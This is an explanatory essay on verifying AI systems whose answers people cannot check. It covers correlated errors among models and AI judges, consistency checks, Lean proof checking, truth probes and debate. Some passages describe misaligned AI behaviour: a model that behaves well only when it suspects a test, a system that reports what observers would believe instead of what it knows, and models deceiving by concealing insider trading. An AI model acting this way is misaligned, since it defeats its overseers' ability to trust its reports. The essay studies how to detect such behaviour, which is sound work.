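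According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, both conclusions are controversial, and rival theorems imply that a small group may be best or that even a huge one remains fallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two main assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Voters may be right about most questions, but a misleading question will mislead many of them at once, so their errors are not independent. On a single misleading question, the votes may well be independent, but each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 30 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of nine is right 10 per cent of the time.

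### How often two systems accept the same false claim

*False agreement* occurs when two evaluators both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often it happens from three numbers. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of false claims that each system accepts, and let *ρ* be their *error correlation*, which is zero if their errors are independent and positive if they tend to accept the same false claims. The rate of false agreement is

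$$FA = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose one system accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent.

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the better system's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
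| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5 per cent here, because the better system accepts only 5 per cent of false claims. In the last row, the weaker system also accepts all of those claims, so consulting it exposes none of the better system's errors. Each system's accuracy is the same in all three rows, so someone who knew only their accuracy could misjudge the rate of false agreement by a factor of ten.

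### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, covering 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked a wrong option at random. On another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.

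Part of this has a fairly innocent explanation. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and so a good model is more likely to choose them. If the right answer to a physics problem is 12.4 and the wrong options are 12.1, 90 and 4,000, two competent models that get it wrong will probably both choose 12.1. That would show that they understand most of the problem, but their agreement would still mislead anyone who relied on it.

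A different group found the same trend with another measure. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted to avoid counting two models as similar merely because both are usually right. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree on 82 per cent by chance. The measure counts only agreement beyond that:

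$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

If the two models agreed on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On questions with more than two options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that choose the same option count as more alike if both are confident than if one is nearly guessing.

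Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate models were more similar to each other. Harder questions produced only slightly higher similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the questions were all multiple choice.

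Better models can make more similar errors and still agree on fewer false claims, because they make fewer errors overall. Suppose two early models each accept 30 per cent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both will accept about 13 per cent of false claims. If two later models each accept only 5 per cent, with a correlation of 0.6, both will accept about 3 per cent. Agreement between the later models is therefore more trustworthy, but mainly because each model is more accurate alone. The second later model is a weaker check on the first, since it rejects only 38 per cent of the false claims the first accepts, compared with 56 per cent for the early pair.

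Shared mistakes also distort the grades that models give each other. A judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right on 71 per cent of questions and a larger Meta model right on 67 per cent. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model had scored 41 per cent and the larger one 51 per cent. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

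### Two models checking the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues directly tested the situation the formula describes. They asked 15 openly available models from five families to judge whether claims from five datasets were true or false. The datasets included simple facts, common misconceptions, film reviews and questions about short passages. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

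On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. On simple facts, the figure was below 3 per cent. Half of the claims in this test were false, so the share would be lower where most claims are true. Even so, a supervisor who accepted whatever two models agreed on would have made many mistakes on the worst dataset.

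Using probes to read the models' internal activity helped somewhat. Both probes in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for pairs of written answers. The rate fell because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were still at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

Choosing a checker from a different model family did little to reduce false agreement. It lowered the probes' error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With a second type of probe, it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The benefit was small because, according to the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement. The rest was the overlap expected from two fallible systems even when their errors are unrelated. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent,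 so developers would do much better to measure it for a particular pair than to rely on the models having different makers.

The models in this test judged each claim without reasoning about it first, and newer systems that reason at length might share fewer errors. The test also used ready-made claims. When one model checks another's work, their errors may be more correlated, because the checker may find the same faulty argument convincing.

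### Contradictions as evidence of shared error

Measuring false agreement normally requires the right answers, which a supervisor lacks on the questions that matter most. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some false agreement without those answers, by extending consistency tests from a single model to two models at once.

One test pairs each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one is true. For example, "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" goes with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and an observer can see this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

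Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10 per cent. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. The consistency floor is therefore 6 per cent, so an observer can be sure the models share at least 6 errors.

In the other 4 pairs, each model accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller". These answers are wrong but consistent, and someone who doesn't know which number is larger can't tell them from correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from the models' verdicts alone can do so either without further assumptions. Similarly, if two systems both accept the A-theory of time and reject the B-theory, they may both be right, or they may both have accepted the false theory and rejected the true one.

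In the experiment, the floor showed that at least 2 to 11 per cent of the claims both models accepted were false, on the three datasets where the true figure was 8 to 37 per cent. The floor is least informative for consistent systems. If a developer trained two models never to contradict themselves, it could fall close to zero while the models kept their shared false beliefs. A high floor therefore proves that two systems share many errors, but a low one is only weak evidence that they share few.

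The probes' confidence helped locate some of the hidden errors. About 10 per cent of the claims that two probes of one type accepted were false, but this rose to about 23 per cent among the tenth of those claims on which the probes were least confident. A supervisor could use confidence to decide which agreed claims to review first, but would still need some way to check them.

### Nine judges and two votes

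Consulting more systems helps much less than the jury theorem suggests if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

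$$k_{\text{effective}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as the panel of models.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and its best member on 71.8 per cent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. That figure would have been about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But on items where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer, the panel was still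 equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel's equivalent to 1.9 votes, perhaps because they reasoned in similar ways.

Correlations between pairs of models can also fail to show how often a whole group fails. Suppose every model fails on the same 5 per cent of questions and errs independently on 10 per cent of the rest. Two models would both fail on about 6 per cent of all questions, while ten models, or a thousand, would all fail on about 5 per cent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as their pairwise correlations implied.

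The form of the question made a large difference. When Chen posed graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of those questions, they all failed on the same 10. Some of the multiple-choice successes were probably lucky guesses. Most of the questions that people can't evaluate are also open-ended, with no list of options that includes the right answer.

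If models can fail in the same way, more agreement can even be a reason to trust their answer less. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) showed this for several kinds of evidence, including legal evidence. Suppose each model is normally right 80 per cent of the time, but on 1 question in 100 a shared flaw makes them all answer yes whatever the truth. Someone who thinks yes and no are equally likely asks the models, and they all answer yes.

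| Models, all answering yes | Probability that yes is right, if errors are independent | The same, allowing for the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 92% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 68% |

In this example, confidence should peak when four models agree and then fall as more join them. Twenty independent models that are each right 80 per cent of the time would all be right together on only about 1 question in 87, so when twenty models all agree, the shared flaw is nearly as likely an explanation as independent correct answers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that even when 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will take each side about 61 per cent of the time. A panel that hardly ever splits may therefore be less independent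 than it looks, or it may be answering questions so easy that every adviser is nearly certain to be right.

### When diversity helps

Adding different models to a panel can make it less accurate if some of them are weak, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models and found that on a set of hard questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98 per cent, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that a panel member had given.

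Combining different models helps when they are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three separate answers from the best model, and the mixed group did better by 2.7 percentage points on average. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement among different models was better than a single model at picking the correct solution from 12 candidates. The gain came from differences in the models' errors and was limited by the errors they shared.

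Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before this training. The weaker models' answers supplied some knowledge that the stronger models lacked.

Scientists have long put more trust in agreement between very different methods. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, using phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in water and radioactive decay. The results roughly agreed. Errors in such different methods were unlikely to produce the same number, so most physicists concluded that molecules were real. Ten language models trained on much of the same writing are more likely to share an error, so their agreement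 is weaker evidence.

New evidence can also be more useful than new opinions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which eight AI-generated answers all agreed. On three ordinary question sets, 13 to 22 per cent of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on a set written to challenge experts, 79 per cent were. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it documents with evidence against its answer overturned 14 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers on the ordinary sets, but only 3 to 6 per cent of the correct ones. Most wrong answers still remained unchanged, and the method requires relevant documents.

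AI systems from many companies could reach the same moral conclusion even if it were false. Suppose ten systems all conclude that harming insects is a serious wrong. They may have recognised a moral truth, but they may also have learned from the same books, or from human raters who preferred the same kind of answer. One way to judge is to ask whether the systems would have answered differently if the conclusion had been false. They surely would have if the question were the boiling point of water, because people would have measured and written down a different number. But if most human writers share a moral mistake, the systems might well agree on it anyway.

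Greater agreement after further thought doesn't prove that AI systems are right either. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI judges were unanimous on 43 per cent of the answers they assessed. After each judge reconsidered without seeing the others' verdicts, they were unanimous on 84 per cent. They may have corrected careless mistakes, or shared habits of reasoning may have led them to the same verdicts.

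Agreement about ethics would be stronger evidence if the systems had learned from very different material, or had started with opposing views and changed their minds for different reasons. Even then, nobody could calculate how strong the evidence was, because that depends on how strongly the systems' errors are correlated, and measuring this requires knowing the right answers. Researchers would have to estimate the correlation on questions they can check and assume that it is no higher on questions they can't.

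## Which mistakes can be found without knowing the right answer?

A teacher who hasn't solved an equation can still check a pupil's solution by putting it back into the equation. Some ways of checking AI systems likewise need neither a list of correct answers nor a second system's opinion. Machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee. Testing a theory's predictions gives a weaker one, and looking for contradictions a weaker one still. Reading a system's internal activity may reveal what it believes, but not whether that belief is true.

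### Proofs that a machine can check

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which lists conditions on *n* on-off switches. Each condition names three switches and holds if at least one of them is in the right position. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches makes every condition hold. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings to try, so each extra switch doubles the work. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that, according to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup>. Apart from less important factors, the new algorithms take time

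$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent is *n* multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below *cn* whatever *c* is.

Nobody could have confirmed this by timing the algorithms. If the constant hidden in the *O* is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent falls to half of *n* only when the puzzle has about 10<sup>77</sup> switches. The refutation therefore needed a proof. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a model at Anthropic found the core algorithm with no human input, so no human discoverer could vouch for its reasoning.

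Both companies published proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file states a theorem formally and gives a proof, which a small program called the *kernel* checks step by step. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. It applies the same rules regardless of who or what wrote the proof and whether anyone can follow it. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines.

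The guarantee depends on the kernel having no serious bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had failed to check part of a definition. A separately written checker did check that part, but an older version of it accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. Developers have since fixed both bugs.

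Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past the main kernel. Two days later, de Moura gave some evidence in their favor, reporting that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that the second checker caught all of them.

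Lean now comes with several checkers (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it, so people still have to trust something without proof. But several different programs would now have to accept a false theorem for it to go unnoticed. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports that people used the new checker in November to test an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

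### Proving the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers", but the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the formal statement is false.

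This slip would do little harm, because every attempt to prove the statement would fail and somebody would find out why. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the definition of running time in a proof about 3-SAT left out some of the algorithm's steps, a slow algorithm could count as fast, and the kernel would still certify the result.

The work needed to rule this out varies. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept its formal statement short so that readers could check it, and that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Since copies of a model tend to share mistakes, a human reader adds more than another copy would. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has read both companies' formal statements by hand. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper,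 but still refutes the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical type of computer, while the papers used a model closer to an ordinary computer. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, has since reported checks that connect the two. Other researchers have found simpler refutations, including one in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). These are further evidence that the result did not come from a quirk in a definition.

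Other theorems are harder to state. Xena reports that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some 290 OpenAI papers came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

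A formal proof may also differ from the explanation that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER-STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, gave a chatbot a true theorem, that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, with a bad proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup> instead of (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot used the right factors, so Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem, and object only to treating it as a check on the written argument. Formalisation can expose faults in a written argument when someone follows it closely while translating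 it. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, found many errors and omissions in a published proof this way, without help from language models.

Proof checkers can even help check philosophical arguments. Kurt Gödel left notes for an argument that derives God's existence from axioms about "positive" properties. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo formalised the argument in 2013, and computers confirmed that the conclusion follows from a later version of the axioms. An automatic prover also found that Gödel's original axioms contradict each other, which philosophers had overlooked for decades. The computers could not determine whether the later axioms are true, which is what believers and atheists would disagree about. If an AI system produced a formal argument that harming insects is wrong, a proof checker could likewise rule out bad logic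 but not false premises.

### Predictions from a theory nobody understands

People can test a theory they don't understand if it predicts something they can observe. AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and nobody can follow in detail how it arrives at a particular shape. In a 2020 contest, the organisers gave it proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and researchers consider about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

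Precise predictions are especially informative. Suppose an AI system proposes a new theory of physics, and people put the odds at 100 to 1 against it. The theory predicts a measurement to several decimal places, and the chance of that result would be only 1 in 1,000 if the theory were false. If the prediction comes true, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by 1,000, which makes them 10 to 1.

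A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but not necessarily the theory. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit because astronomers had not accounted for Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, who had worked out where Neptune would be, later tried to explain a small drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success. This time Newton's theory of gravity was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the drift in 1915. Observation corrected Le Verrier's error, but it took more than fifty years.

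Experiments can't correct an error when the right and wrong theories predict the same observations. Michelson and Morley's experiments ruled out the luminiferous aether as most physicists had imagined it, but Hendrik Lorentz developed a version that survived. In his theory, motion through the aether shortens rulers and slows clocks by exactly the amounts needed to make the aether undetectable. It makes the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity, which physicists generally prefer because it is simpler. If an AI system chose the wrong theory from such a pair, that theory would pass every experimental test that the right one passes.

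Sometimes a clever argument makes such a dispute testable. In the 1930s Einstein and others suspected that quantum mechanics was incomplete, and that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. For decades this looked like a question for philosophers. In 1964 John Bell proved that if such properties exist and nothing travels faster than light, measurements on distant particles can match only up to a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts that they will exceed the limit, and experiments from 1972 onwards found that they do. AI systems might discover more tests of this kind, including for some questions that now seem hopeless. But such tests can exist only where rival theories make different predictions, and the A-theory and B-theory of time may make the same ones.

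The same problem arises in safety assessments. A safe model and a model that behaves well only when it might be under test would both behave well in every test they recognise, so passing even 10,000 such tests doesn't show which kind a model is. Researchers can learn more from tests that the model doesn't recognise, if they can build them.

### Contradictions

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two ways of fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the first option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When another group read the same option as "400 people will die", only 22 per cent chose it. The difference showed that the wording had swayed many people, but not which option was better.

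*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same idea to AI systems. Its tests use questions where people know how the right answers must be related, even though they don't know the answers themselves. For example, a football team can't win a tournament without surviving the first round. If a forecaster gives the team a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the first round, at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

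Fluri and colleagues ran their main test on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. Leela scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They looked for pairs of positions that should have the same score. For instance, if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the score. Turning the board should not change the score either if there are no pawns and castling is not possible.

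| Change that should not affect the score | Positions tested | Score differs by more than 0.1 | Score differs by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

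Large contradictions were rare. In one example, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move was played, Leela's estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate. A beginner who compared the two estimates could see that something was wrong.

When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but some remained. A program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse found up to nine times as many as random testing did.

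Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasting and law, where answers often can't be checked at the time. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse in a later year, although a record can only stay the same or improve. In bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. These models are now very old, and the best of the newer ones in *Latent Coherence* came close to obeying the laws of probability.

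A later paper by Paleka, Tramèr and others, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measures contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that a candidate will win and a 60 per cent chance that the candidate will not. A trader could sell the forecaster a $1 bet on each outcome for 60 cents, collect $1.20, and pay out $1 whoever won. The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate when judged against the actual results. The paper also describes a way to repair contradictions, which would change both forecasts in this example to 50 per cent. The trader could no longer make a sure profit, but the new forecast would still be badly wrong if the candidate had a 95 per cent chance of winning.

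A system must therefore be consistent to be right about everything, but a consistent system can still be wrong. A chess program that overvalued bishops would pass the rotation test every time, because turning the board doesn't change the number of bishops. Two systems that share a false belief can also be perfectly consistent with each other, so the consistency floor only sets a minimum on their shared errors.

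Even when an error produces a contradiction, someone has to find it. If a Go program assumes the best play from both sides, its estimate of its chances shouldn't fall just because the opponent has moved. KataGo's estimates broke this rule when it lost a ring of stones, but a tester would first have had to find the moves that led to that loss.

Inconsistency is also easier to identify in chess than in ethics, because the rules of chess guarantee that certain positions are equally good. Suppose an AI system condemns harming bees but not mites. A critic might call this inconsistent, and the system might reply that bees are much more likely to feel pain. Whether that difference justifies the two verdicts is itself a moral question, so the critic can't decide whether they conflict without taking a moral view.

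### What a system knows and what people would believe

A system might also know the right answer and not report it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera and ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They want it to report what it knows, but they might accidentally train it to predict what a person watching the camera would believe.

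| What has happened | What the camera shows | Answer if the system reports what it knows | Answer if it reports what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A thief has taken the diamond | an empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief has taken the diamond and put a picture in front of the camera | the diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

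Developers can grade the system's answers in the first two situations, but both ways of answering get full marks. In the third, people who trust the camera would mark the honest answer wrong. More training of the same kind could therefore teach the system to report what people would believe. The system in Friedl and colleagues' example had the same fault, because it learned to predict an engineer's verdict on computer code.

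One possible solution is to ignore the system's answers and use a probe, a simple formula for telling true sentences from false ones by the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads them. A researcher fits the formula using thousands of sentences already known to be true or false. If the model represents truth in roughly the same way on other subjects, the probe may work there too.

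Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever a question contained the name "Bob". The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the performance lost when Bob appeared, and 75 per cent when the questions were harder than those used to build the probe. So the models had often represented the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. But the researchers knew the right answers. On a question nobody can check, they could not tell whether a probe had stopped working or had started to detect what people would believe.

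### Finding truth without labels

*Contrast-consistent search* tries to build a probe without using any known answers. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France: yes" and "Paris is in France: no". The method looks for a formula that assigns the two statements probabilities *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub> with the smallest possible penalty:

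$$\text{penalty}=\left[p_{\text{yes}}-(1-p_{\text{no}})\right]^2+\min(p_{\text{yes}},p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. A probe that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.01, while one that assigns 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers.

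But the penalty contains nothing specific to truth. A probe that gets every answer wrong has the same penalty as one that gets every answer right. Many other features also have opposite values in the two statements of a pair. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice to each text, and the method often found a probe for Alice's opinion. On uncheckable questions, the method might similarly find a probe for what most people think, which would look just as consistent as a probe for the model's own belief.

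More recent work has concentrated on catching lies, with mixed results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on a version of Meta's Llama model in several settings where it behaved deceptively, for example by concealing insider trading. When set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues assembled more than 70,000 examples of lies and honest answers in *Liars' Bench* (2025), and found that existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation alone. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Patrick Haller and colleagues found that probes became worse at separating true from false statements when the wording was unlike the text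 that models usually learn from. Probes might also do worse on hard philosophical questions, which often involve unusual wording and cases.

### When a perfect reading doesn't help

If researchers overcame all these difficulties and could read a system's beliefs perfectly, they would catch every lie, including the false report about the diamond. They would also notice when the system was only guessing. But if it sincerely believed something false, reading that belief would not show them that it was false. Reading the minds of physicists in 1880, for example, would have revealed a sincere belief in the aether, but not that the aether didn't exist.

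KataGo was a similar case. It displays its estimated chance of winning, so nobody needed a probe to learn that the estimate was high, and there was no lower estimate hidden inside the program. Gorbett and colleagues' probes had the same limitation, since they still classified some false claims as true.

It may help more to read a system's reasons. *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, 2016) describes a program deliberately trained on photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. The program learned to label an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. Of 27 students who had studied machine learning, 10 said they trusted the program after seeing some of its verdicts. Only 3 did after seeing which parts of the pictures it relied on. The students could recognize the mistake because they already knew that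 a snowy background doesn't make an animal a wolf. If an AI system based a moral conclusion on some subtle feature of insect brains, people might understand exactly what the reason was and still not know whether it was a good one.

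## Can a debate between AI systems lead a weaker judge to the truth?

The students who caught the wolf program's mistake could do so because someone had pointed out the snow. In *debate*, a second AI system has that job, and it is rewarded for showing a judge what is wrong with the first system's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic procedure. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true, useful information. That system wins and the other loses, and training makes each more likely to argue in ways that win. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. After training, people can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

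Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway through loses, so the judge follows one line of argument and doesn't have to consider every other fact about Alaska and Bali.

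The proposal depends on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to refute only one. If so, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training should lead both debaters to do it. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the hope holds for a particular kind of question.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

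One example concerns counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes between 1 and 16, when there are really 6. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 16. So Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 7, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, picks a false one. They then divide that half in the same way, and continue until one number is left, which the judge can test.

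| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. If she had said 6, she could have given the true figure every time, and Bob would have had no false figure to attack. Each extra round doubles the range they can cover, while the judge still tests only one number. Twenty rounds cover about a million numbers, and 100 rounds cover about 10<sup>30</sup>.

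The judge may not need to understand the terms in an argument to judge it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to a single inference about "functors" and "adjoints". Someone who has never met these terms may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. They admit this idea will make readers uneasy, because people may be bad at checking such statements. It is also less promising in fields other than mathematics, where much reasoning uses concepts that nobody can define precisely.

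### How far a limited judge can reach

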